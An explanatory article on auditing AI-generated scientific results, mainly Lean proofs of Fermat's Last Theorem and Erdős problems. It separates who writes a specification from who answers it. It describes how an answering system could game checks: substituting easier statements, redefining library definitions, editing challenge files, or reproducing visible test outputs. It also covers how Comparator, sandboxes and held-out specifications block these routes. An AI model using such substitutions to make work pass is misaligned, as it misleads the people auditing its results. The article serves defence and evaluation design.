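# Separating who writes the specification from who produces the answer when auditing AI science

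## What a specification is and how an answer can miss the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce scientific results with little human help, such as proofs of open conjectures, predictions about proteins and cells, and analyses of experimental data. An auditor has to establish both that a result is correct and that it answers the question people asked. A correct result can answer a different question, because a small change in wording often turns a hard problem into an easy one. Some safeguards therefore have people, or an AI system independent of the one under audit, write down what will count as an answer before the audited system looks for one.

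The *intended question* is what the people who posed a problem wanted to know, even if their wording didn't capture it. The *specification* is the fixed text, formal statement, measurement or test suite against which an auditor judges an answer. The *answering system* is the AI system, or the team of AI and humans, whose result is being audited. Software can often check that an answer meets its specification, but people have to judge whether the specification expresses the intended question, because that question exists only in people's minds and in informal prose.

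### Lean and what its kernel checks

The division is sharpest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof completely once someone has written it in a formal language. The most widely used such language is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. He and one graduate student wrote all of its code for several years, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of an argument. A mathematician writes a *formal statement*, a theorem or conjecture in Lean's notation without its proof, and then supplies the proof separately.

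Few Lean users write out every logical step of a proof. They call tactics, small programs that assemble the steps, and each tactic outputs a proof term, a full record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic. A small core program, the *kernel*, does nothing but accept or reject that term. Lean's reference manual explains that a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system. The kernel is deliberately small, and *What is the kernel?*, a technical description of the program, defines it as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. A user can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry`, but Lean records the gap as an extra axiom, and a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

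Most formal statements rely on *Mathlib*, the community library of definitions and theorems. It holds more than 100,000 definitions and 220,000 theorems, according to its statistics page. A Lean statement about prime numbers refers to the library's definition of a prime, which refers to further definitions, and the meaning of the statement depends on all of them. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives a toy example of what can go wrong, in which a library defines `IsPrime(p)` to mean that p is a prime greater than 3. Lean will accept a proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 on division by 6. A reader who assumes that `IsPrime` has its usual meaning will believe this holds for all primes, but 2 and 3 are counterexamples.

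*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) breaks the route from a problem to a published score into steps: someone takes an informal problem, translates it into Lean, gives it to a prover, runs the kernel on the result and reports the outcome. The kernel provides certainty at only one of these steps, where it establishes that the proof proves the formal statement. It cannot detect a false or ambiguous source problem, or a *misformalization*, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal one it is supposed to express. Lean's manual makes the same distinction in its chapter on validating proofs, which separates the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from the question "what does the theorem statement mean".

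### Auditing from the output alone

An auditor would learn a lot by rerunning the answering system with variations of the question and comparing the answers, but often only the developer can do this. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a result by an unreleased research version of Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeros of a certain function lie. The model had raised the proven lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at the company validated the paper, two outside experts examined it on short notice, and Claude also produced a formally verifiable proof. Everyone else had only the paper and the proof to examine.

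The same was true a few weeks later of a much larger artefact, the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic released in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. An internal research model produced the proof over 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to prove the theorem in Lean, described his check in *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. He compiled the more than 13 million lines of code, which took nearly 20 times as long as compiling the whole of Mathlib, and ran Comparator, a tool that tests a finished proof against a separately written statement.

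Buzzard did not have to read 13 million lines to know that the theorem holds, which is the main advantage of fixing the statement separately. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), discussing Lean proofs for engineering, points out that once people have verified the statement, correctness depends only on the kernel. This matters because checking is now the bottleneck. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) used groups of AI agents in several fields of theoretical research and within weeks had more drafts and proofs than they could review in months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of the respondents whose work AI had sped up spent over a quarter of the time they saved checking its output.

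The saving is limited, however, because a one-line statement can depend on hundreds of definitions. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* argues that inspecting every symbol becomes impractical as the number of statements grows. Even a complete review of one version of a library would not cover later updates.

### Fermat's equation without the word "positive"

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Leaving out the word "positive" makes the claim false, because a, b and c can then be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ disproves it in one line.

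The slip is easy to make in Lean, whose symbol for the natural numbers, ℕ, includes zero. Here are two formal statements, in which ∀ means "for every" and an arrow means "implies":

```lean
-- zero excluded
∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → ∀ a b c : ℕ,
  a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

-- the three conditions left out
∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* rules out trivial solutions of this kind. *Fermat's Last Theorem*, from the project at Imperial College London, notes that the theorem can be stated in many ways and derives the traditional wording, with positive integers, from Mathlib's version.

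Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, use the missing condition to show that formal verification does not rule out translation errors. An AI system that wrongly assumes a, b and c may be zero could produce a formally certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. They think formalization can greatly reduce the need for careful human review but cannot eliminate it. The certified answer would be the same whoever made the mistake, but the remedy depends on which of four places the mistake entered.

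**Substitution** means that the answering system, intentionally or not, replaces the specification, or a definition it relies on, with an easier one. For example, the specification excludes zero, but the system writes its own Lean version without that condition and disproves that version instead. The statement can also look unchanged while a definition it uses is different, such as a home-made definition of "positive integer" that admits zero. Two definitions in Mathlib show how small the visible change can be. `FermatLastTheoremWith` expresses Fermat's Last Theorem for a chosen exponent and number system. `FermatLastTheoremWith'`, with an apostrophe, is a relaxed variant that is useful in its own right, but Mathlib's documentation notes that it holds trivially over any field. The rational numbers form a field, and over them the real theorem is exactly as hard as over the integers, since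 one can multiply out the denominators. A proof of the relaxed variant over the rationals would therefore have almost no content, despite its famous name. Klowden and Tao add in a footnote that someone could in theory "hack" mathematics by subtly manipulating key definitions in a library such as Mathlib.

**Faulty specification.** Here the independent author forgets to exclude zero and gives the answering system the second of the two statements above. The system correctly answers that statement with 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The resulting Lean file could be identical to the one produced by substitution, so an auditor needs a record of who wrote the statement to tell the two cases apart. Comparing the answer with the specification exposes a substitution, but a faulty specification matches its answer, so someone has to compare the specification with the intended question. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving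 Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) lists the usual defects: an omitted hypothesis, an incorrect type or function encoding, or a weakened conclusion. The benchmark's creators compared formal and informal versions by hand only for selected statements they judged risky, so they give no figure for how many of their statements are faithful overall.

**Unsettled question.** Fermat wrote his claim in the margin of a book in 1637. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) gives a translation that begins "It is impossible to separate a cube into two cubes" and goes on to higher powers. The translation omits the word "positive", which appears in the modern wording beside it. If zero counts as a cube, then 1³ = 1³ + 0³ separates a cube into two cubes. Nobody reads Fermat this way, because mathematicians settled the convention long ago,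 but a recent problem with few readers may have no settled convention. Its wording then has several defensible readings, and nobody has chosen between them before the answer arrives. Someone who wrote a faulty specification would admit a mistake when asked about the zero solution, whereas someone who posed an unsettled question might honestly reply that the case had never come up. Anyone who chooses a reading at that stage already knows which one the answer satisfies.

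**Overstated report.** Suppose an answering system proves the theorem only for exponent 3, with zero properly excluded, and its developer announces a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean file is sound and accurately states what was proved, but the announcement also covers infinitely many exponents that nobody has checked. Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* contains this special case, which a team from a conference in Luminy formalized in March 2024 and which its entry correctly labels as the case n = 3. Anthropic's proof could have invited a similar error, because its new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, as Buzzard noted. The smaller ones are within reach of earlier formal work by other mathematicians. The goal was the statement for all exponents, so the kernel would not have accepted the new argument without the missing cases. News coverage has no such check,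 and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had to explain that the result about the zeta function's zeros was not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic had not claimed to have proved.

### What a separation can fix

Separating the specification from the answer involves deciding who writes the specification, when they finalize it, and what the answering system can read or change. An arrangement can be strict about one of these decisions and loose about the others.

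In the Fermat run, humans wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Claude agents wrote the statements of some 30,000 intermediate theorems, checked one another's statements and proved them. This was enough for the theorem itself, because the goal mentions only natural numbers, addition and powers, and a badly worded intermediate statement cannot make a false goal pass the kernel. A mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate theorem, such as one about modular curves, has less assurance because the agents wrote both its statement and its proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a common compromise, in which its authors wrote their Lean code with the help of an AI assistant and then reviewed the statements against their original results. That review can catch a substitution if the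 reviewers are careful. When a separate party writes the specification, a substitution can be detected by comparing the answer with it, but that party can also make a mistake in the specification.

When a specification is written matters most for unsettled questions. People who choose a reading before any answer exists cannot pick the one that suits the answer. Mathlib's contributors had written their statement of Fermat's Last Theorem while the Lean proof was still "ongoing", according to the library's documentation. Preregistration, a public and time-stamped record of hypotheses and planned analyses, serves the same purpose in the empirical sciences. An early specification can still be wrong, for example if its author left out "positive", and a corrected version is a new specification with a later date.

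An answering system may be able to change the specification, read it, or both. It can change the specification without editing its text, for example by redefining a symbol or importing a library that alters the meaning of a word. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones, and for high-risk cases it advises people to write the statement in a trusted environment and check the submitted proof against it. The manual still lists human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks. A prover has to read the theorem it is to prove, and this does no harm because a proof must cover every case. But a system that can see the expected outputs of a finite test can reproduce them without solving the problem. For measurements and test suites, the remedy is a *held-out specification*, one that the answering system cannot see while it works.

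None of the three controls prevents an overstated report, because the overstatement happens after the check, when somebody describes the result. For each of the following cases from mathematics, biology, clinical trials and psychology, we therefore ask who wrote the specification, when they finalized it, what the answering system could read or change, and which of the four routes remained open.

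## Correct answers to unintended versions of Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a prolific mathematician who died in 1996, left unsolved questions throughout his papers and problem collections. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, launched a website that gathers them. The site listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them solved, when Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used it to test an AI system in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

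Erdős sometimes posed problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. He also asked some questions more than once with different conditions, and occasionally misstated his own problem. The specification therefore depends on Erdős, on Bloom's transcription and, for a formal proof, on whoever translates the problem into Lean.

Mistakes can survive for a long time because few people look at most of the problems. The label "open" on the website means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT 5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. A slip that makes a problem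 trivial may go unnoticed until an AI system tries every problem on the list.

### Aletheia's 63 correct answers

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 Erdős problems then marked as open. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in verifier judged 212 of them potentially correct. Most of the human mathematicians who checked these answers were not specialists in the relevant areas, so they first threw out wrong answers quickly, accepting some errors of judgement, until 27 candidates remained. Specialists then examined these closely and consulted outside experts when they could not tell whether a correct answer was new.

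The team reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers and marked the other 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were *technically correct*, meaning the argument was valid for some reading of the problem's words. Only 13 of the 63 were also *responsive*, meaning they answered the question Erdős intended. The remaining 50 were "mathematically vacuous", and many were trivial.

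About four in five of the correct answers did not address the intended question. Of the 13 that did, nine matched solutions already in the literature, which Aletheia had either located or rediscovered. The other four seemed new, but two of them settled only part of a problem with several parts. Technical correctness was also partly a matter of judgement. One of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051 rejected it over a step that the other four considered standard.

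A few of the 50 misses came from words that Bloom or Erdős had dropped or miscopied, but most came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. For example, the "convolution" of two functions f and g at n can be the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, or over all pairs with ab = n. Bloom's website lists its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. Aletheia therefore had an incomplete specification, and someone who compared its answer with the problem text alone would have found nothing wrong.

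The fault in the listed version of Problem 75 goes back to Erdős himself. The problem concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give joined vertices different colours. The problem is to find a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, whose finite parts all contain large sets of vertices with no lines between them. Aletheia correctly reduced the listed problem to a theorem from 2020, but outside experts then told the team that the listed wording was not the intended one. Bloom had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated the problem, though Erdős stated it properly in two other papers.

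Feng and colleagues print both wordings of a stronger form of the problem. The correct one also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices, but another of their internal models had answered the wording without that condition. The team repaired that answer by adding an assumption, and the graph in the repaired version has 2^ℵ₁ vertices. This is more than ℵ₁, so the graph does not answer the corrected question. Comparing the answer with the website, or the website with the 1995 paper, would not have exposed the fault.

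The 50 out of 63 is partly a selection effect. Problems accidentally made trivial by their wording are easier than correctly worded ones, so a system of limited ability will solve many of the flawed problems and few of the sound ones. A stronger system, or one that had read the website's conventions, would probably have a better ratio. Requiring Lean proofs would not be enough, since Feng and colleagues note that an expert would still have to judge whether a verified proof addresses the intended meaning.

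### Problem 124

Two days before the Aletheia run began, a Lean proof had already caused a public argument of this kind. Problem 124 asks when every large enough integer is a sum of distinct powers of some chosen bases. The bases are whole numbers 3 ≤ d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ that satisfy

Σᵢ 1/(dᵢ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, for instance, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Write P(d, k) for the set of all sums of distinct powers of d with exponent at least k, counting zero as the empty sum. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the current Lean version, separates two readings:

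- **Easy version:** every sufficiently large n equals a₁ + … + aᵣ with each aᵢ in P(dᵢ, 0).
- **Hard version:** for every k ≥ 1, if the bases have no common factor greater than 1, every sufficiently large n equals a₁ + … + aᵣ with each aᵢ in P(dᵢ, k).

The hard version comes from *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996). The easy version appeared in two fairly obscure 1997 problem collections by Erdős alone. The visible difference is that the easy version allows the exponent zero, so each base also contributes the number 1. The condition about common factors is necessary only in the hard version, where bases 3 and 6, for example, would produce only multiples of 3.

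The extra 1s make the easy version follow from a known result called Brown's criterion. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, starting with the 1s and repeating a number if several bases produce it. Brown's criterion guarantees that every positive integer is a sum of distinct entries if the list starts with 1 and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of everything before it. To check this condition, take any entry x and any base d. If dᵐ is the first power of d that is at least x, the smaller powers add up to

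1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Summing these amounts over all the bases gives at least (x − 1) · Σᵢ 1/(dᵢ − 1), which is at least x − 1 by the assumption on the bases. So the criterion applies, and every positive integer has the required form.

The same argument fails in the hard version. If the powers start at dᵏ, the sum for each base shrinks to (dᵐ − dᵏ)/(d − 1), and the total can fall short of x − 1. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and k = 1, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no combination gives 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The question in the hard version is whether there are always only finitely many such gaps.

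In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the AI company Harmonic, applied its theorem-proving system Aristotle to the problem. Within hours Aristotle had proved the easy version in Lean. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Alexeev said he believed the Lean statement was faithful to a strengthening of the conjecture on Bloom's page. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev said that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute". Mindplex also quotes Tao, who explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, and that nobody had noticed until Alexeev ran Aristotle on it.

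In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) asked on 30 November whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem would first have to confirm that the Lean statement was right and that the literature did not already contain a solution. He suspected an issue with Google DeepMind's formal statement, though he had not read it carefully.

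Bloom replied in the same thread, about three hours after it opened, that the proof was correct and answered a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source. But he said this was the easier of two versions, and the proof seemed to have no bearing on the harder one. He considered the easier version about as difficult as a mathematical competition problem. He also doubted that it meant much that the problem had been open for 30 years, since he himself had copied it onto the website without trying to solve it.

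Aristotle proved the version on Bloom's page, so it did not substitute an easier question. Whether that page was a faulty specification depends on what Erdős had in mind. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have been thinking of the hard version and miswritten it. He also mentioned weak evidence against this: the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it. If Erdős meant the easy version, Aristotle answered his question. Nobody can ask him now, and the Lean proof does not show which version he meant. An accurate announcement would have named the version that Aristotle proved.

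### AlphaProof Nexus and the meaning of "density"

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, kept the answering system further from the specification. They used all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of open problems written in Lean. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, receives a file with the theorem and a gap where the proof should be. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may edit, and a validator checks that the agent has not changed the statement unsafely. For a yes-or-no question, the agent can also fill in the answer. The team stopped a search if it had found no proof after 3,000 rounds.

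AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine of the 353 statements for a few hundred dollars per problem. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement captured the original conjecture. The paper's abstract describes these as "9 of 353 open Erdős problems", but several statements are parts or variants of one problem, and the paper's list of results marks the variants. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, which introduces a benchmark of open Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) grouped the nine statements into seven problems and counted four as unambiguously resolved.

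| Problem | What AlphaProof Nexus settled | Status according to Adamczewski and Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two of three parts | Still open |
| 26 | A variant posed by Tenenbaum | Resolved |
| 125 | The question about lower density | Resolved |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Still open |
| 152 | The main question | Resolved |
| 741 | Both parts, with "density" in part (i) read as upper density | Marked solved, but only after interpretation |
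| 846 | The main question | Resolved |

Solving a variant can still answer the original question. For problem 26, AlphaProof Nexus disproved a weaker claim than the one Erdős had asked about, which means the original claim is also false. A proof about a variant of problem 138 leaves the main question open because the result for the variant doesn't imply an answer to it.

Problem 741 is unsettled, and the difficulty lies in the word "density". The density of a set of positive integers is meant to express the share of integers that belong to it. If the proportion of integers up to N that belong to the set approaches a limit as N grows, that limit is the exact (or natural) density. But the proportion may keep oscillating. For example, the numbers with an odd number of binary digits (1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, and so on) make up 21 of the first 31 positive integers but only 21 of the first 63. Their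 proportion keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3, so they have an upper density of 2/3 and a lower density of 1/3, but no exact density.

Part (i) of the problem starts with a set A and the set A + A of all sums of two of its members. If A + A has positive density, can one always split A into two disjoint sets A₁ and A₂ so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density? Writing d for exact density, d⁺ for upper density and d⁻ for lower density, there are three readings:

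- **Exact:** if d(A + A) > 0, some split has d(A₁ + A₁) > 0 and d(A₂ + A₂) > 0. AlphaProof Nexus disproved this.
- **Upper:** if d⁺(A + A) > 0, some split has d⁺(A₁ + A₁) > 0 and d⁺(A₂ + A₂) > 0. AlphaProof Nexus proved this.
- **Lower:** if d⁻(A + A) > 0, some split has d⁻(A₁ + A₁) > 0 and d⁻(A₂ + A₂) > 0. This remains open, according to Adamczewski and Bloom.

The same system answered no to one reading and yes to another. These answers are consistent because the exact reading assumes more about A + A but also requires more of the two halves, whose densities must exist. A counterexample to the exact reading could simply make one proportion oscillate, which may have little to do with what Erdős wanted to know.

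The Lean statement of problem 741 originally used exact density. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the wording changed to "upper density" only after their agent had solved the exact version, and that the agent then solved the new version too. The change was reasonable, and the order of events suggests that people didn't choose upper density to fit an existing proof. Still, the problem's status depends on a choice people made after the first answer arrived, since the problem would still be open if they had chosen lower density.

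Problem 125 had a similar correction, but it mattered much less. The problem concerns sums a + b, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only those digits in base 4. After the agent's first proof, the wording changed from "density" to "lower density". AlphaProof Nexus then showed that the lower density of these sums is zero, so the proportion of integers up to N that are such sums repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero as N grows and cannot converge to a positive value. The claim of positive density is therefore false under both the old wording and the new one. When a question turns out to be ambiguous, it helps to check whether the answer holds under each reading.

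If the person who posed a problem is alive, an auditor can ask what they meant. AlphaProof Nexus solved a version of problem 57 from the mathematician Ben Green's list. In that version, certain functions take real values. Green told the team that he had meant complex values, which made the problem harder. The agent could not solve the intended version directly, but numerical experiments suggested a counterexample, and the agent then proved in Lean that the counterexample works.

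### What an easy answer is worth

A correct answer to an easy reading of a problem is still valid and can be useful. The easy version of problem 124 had been in print since 1997, and mathematicians now know that it is true and why. Tsoukalas and colleagues list detecting faulty formal statements as one use of their agent, and Feng and colleagues plan to propose revised wordings for the 50 problems that Aletheia answered vacuously. Joseph Myers, another participant in the thread Nguyễn started, observed that one can often reformulate such a problem to keep its idea and remove the easy argument. He suggested testing AI systems on everything in Formal Conjectures and publishing the faulty statements they expose along with the successes and failures.

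But an easy answer is useful in this way only if someone recognizes it as one, and that takes expert time. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and most arduous step of their project was checking whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, rather than generating and checking proofs. Most of Aletheia's misreadings also revealed little about the problems, since the website had already explained the conventions that Aletheia lacked. At best, they showed that each problem should state its conventions in full.

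A proof that works only because a word is missing from the problem statement gives mathematicians much less to build on than the solution to Problem 728 did. That problem asks how large a certain gap between whole numbers can be under a divisibility condition on factorials. Feng and colleagues list it among the problems that AI systems solved autonomously, though their co-author Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the result, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) credits Alexeev with running Aristotle to simplify the proof and Tao with observing that the theorem was not yet in its best possible form. The mathematician Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work seems to have inspired the solution, later explored the ideas in a paper of his own.

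The reply also doesn't justify how people count results. Someone who hears that an AI system has solved an Erdős problem will assume that it answered what Erdős wanted to know, but 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers did not. When a problem has several candidate questions, Bloom now avoids this in FrontierMath Erdős by choosing in advance the one that best captures the spirit of the problem, which is usually the hardest.

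## FrontierMath Erdős and the Comparator check on locked Lean statements

Choosing a reading in advance helps only if the answering system must then answer that reading. FrontierMath Erdős enforces this with Comparator, the program that Buzzard ran on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, first wrote Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions. According to Lean FRO's *Comparator* documentation, the program judges proofs from people or systems that the auditor doesn't trust.

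The auditor supplies a *challenge file*, a short Lean file that contains the theorem and the definitions it needs, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Whoever claims to have a proof supplies a solution file, which repeats the theorem and proves it. A challenge file for one case of Fermat's Last Theorem could look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

def PositiveNat (n : ℕ) : Prop := n ≠ 0

theorem fermat_cubes (a b c : ℕ) :
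    PositiveNat a → PositiveNat b → PositiveNat c →
    a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 ≠ c ^ 3 := sorry
```

In *FRO's new verifier*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Rute (2025) asked how the program, which was then still in development, would work. Its developer, Henrik Böving, replied that the auditor trusts the challenge file and assumes the solution file could be "arbitrarily evil".

### From two files to a verdict

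Comparator works through the files in this order:

1. It compiles the challenge file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a running program can change. A separate program exports the compiled statement and definitions, and Comparator reads this export instead of the compiled file.
2. It compiles and exports the solution file in the same way, but separately. Compiling a Lean file can run code that its author wrote, and the sandbox keeps that code away from the challenge file and the verdict.
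3. It compares the two exports. The theorem must be identical in both, and so must every definition it depends on, including the definitions behind those definitions. A solution to the example above that let `PositiveNat` include zero would fail at this step, even though its theorem would look the same.
4. It compares the axioms that the proof uses with a list that the auditor has permitted. The list normally holds Lean's three standard axioms: `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets equivalent objects count as one, and `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice. A proof with a gap fails here, since `sorry` counts as an extra axiom.
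5. It sends the entire solution through the kernel again, so the verdict doesn't rely on any earlier report that the file compiled without errors.

Comparator compares statements literally. Böving confirmed in the thread that equivalence to the statement in the challenge file is not enough.

A positive verdict from Comparator guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge and uses only the permitted axioms, and that the Lean kernel accepts the proof.

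These guarantees require the auditor to trust the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings. They also require Comparator, the kernel, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware to work correctly. The Lean FRO offers some protection against a kernel error by letting Comparator also run the proof through a second kernel, nanoda, in which case a false proof would have to get past both.

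The auditor must also not have compiled the solution outside the sandbox beforehand, because doing so could have altered the challenge file. This requirement worried Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on problem 124 and often works on a solution file for a long time before finishing it. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, answered that the person writing a proof can compile it as often as they like, as long as the challenge file is stored somewhere safe. For the strictest check, someone combines the two files on a fresh machine.

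In October 2025 Böving timed a full recheck of a recent proof of an Erdős problem at 20 seconds on one processor core. That is fast enough for a final verdict but too slow for training an AI system, where expensive processors sit idle while software checks each batch of proofs. *AXLE* (2026) describes a faster tool that also compares a proof with a separate statement file. It assumes that everything in Lean's working environment passed through the kernel in the normal way and doesn't recheck it. AXLE's developers think this is rarely a problem for typical AI-generated proofs. Böving was reluctant to add a fast mode to Comparator because people would no longer know what a positive verdict meant. An auditor who hears that a proof was verified by software should therefore find out which checker ran and with what settings.

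### Which files the answering system can edit

Few people used Comparator at first. In December 2025, Alexeev told Rute that he checked his proofs by hand or with his own script, which he called "definitely easily exploitable". By autumn 2026, the Lean FRO was using Comparator as the only test in its public benchmark, LeanEval.

In Lean FRO's *Lean Eval*, people write each problem statement once in a trusted file, and software generates a separate workspace for each problem. Solvers write in `Submission.lean` and helper files beside it, but do not edit the challenge file, the settings or a fixed file that connects the submitted theorem to the challenge. A problem counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the submission and both kernels accept the proof. Solvers may use certain extra libraries in their proofs, but problem statements may not import them.

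Each LeanEval statement has a revision number, and each recorded result identifies the exact version of the benchmark, so an auditor can tell whether a system solved a problem before or after its statement was corrected. One remaining weakness is that LeanEval accepts solutions in two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. Automated tests confirm that every statement compiles in both, but they do not check that it means the same thing in both. Its meaning could differ if a Mathlib definition changed between the two versions.

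*AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, builds on LeanEval's workspaces and gives the AI agent a disposable copy. The agent can read the challenge file, but the graders take only its submission files, so changes the agent makes elsewhere have no effect.

The arrangement in *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026) was much looser. Its human authors gave the AI system AxiomProver a text file with three theorems in ordinary mathematical language. AxiomProver then wrote both the Lean statements and the proofs. Comparator could confirm that two such files match, but not that the Lean statements express the three theorems, because AxiomProver made that translation itself.

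### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen before the answers

Adamczewski and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős in response to complaints Tao made in a 2026 lecture about the evidence on AI and mathematics. Companies announce only their successes, so outsiders can't tell how many problems their systems tried. They also often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. A fixed list of problems and a fixed budget remove most of this uncertainty.

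Bloom chose the problems from the 652 open on his website in August 2026. He required that a solution, if a human had produced it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He had earlier criticized using his whole website as a benchmark, partly because its problems vary so much in difficulty. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, gives his rough estimate that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then.

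Choosing prominent problems probably also reduces the risk that a problem's wording makes it accidentally easy, as with problem 124, because specialists have long studied most of Bloom's 68. A new translation into Lean could still introduce this flaw, since their scrutiny covers only the wording in the literature.

Contributors to Formal Conjectures, the library that AlphaProof Nexus used, had already written 50 of the Lean statements. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that represented it best. An AI system translated the other 18 problems into Lean, and Bloom checked each translation against the original problem. The answering systems could read all the statements but had no part in choosing them.

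For some problems, including 138, Bloom chose in advance among several candidate questions. Problem 138 concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N for which every two-colouring of the integers from 1 to N contains k equally spaced integers of the same colour. The benchmark question is whether W(k)^(1/k) tends to infinity, which would mean that W(k) eventually outgrows every fixed exponential. A proof of the variant that AlphaProof Nexus settled would score nothing. The benchmark uses only the first part of each of problems 208 and 812.

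The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the smallest number of colours that can colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, unless the usual axioms do not settle it. The problem needed a different treatment because Formal Conjectures leaves a blank for the number, and Comparator cannot check by itself whether what someone writes in a blank is an acceptable answer. The Lean FRO gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example. If a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the hypothesis, and the expected answer is "true" or "false", a solver can fill in the hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. That proof is valid but worthless, so the Lean FRO requires an additional check, possibly by a human, for every answer written in a blank.

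Adamczewski and Bloom avoided the blank by writing three conjectures, which state that the number is exactly 5, exactly 6 and exactly 7. A system can prove or disprove each one, and the verdict needs no human judgement. However, a disproof of "exactly 5" would count as one of the 68 even though it would leave open whether the number is 6 or 7.

### Why a disproof has to count

An open conjecture may turn out to be false, but a system can still solve the FrontierMath Erdős task by proving its negation. The only exception would be a conjecture that can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms. Some other benchmarks of open problems ask for a concrete object, such as a graph with certain properties, which a program can then test. These tasks are impossible if no such object exists. In one such benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, the organizers estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems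 are unsolvable for this reason.

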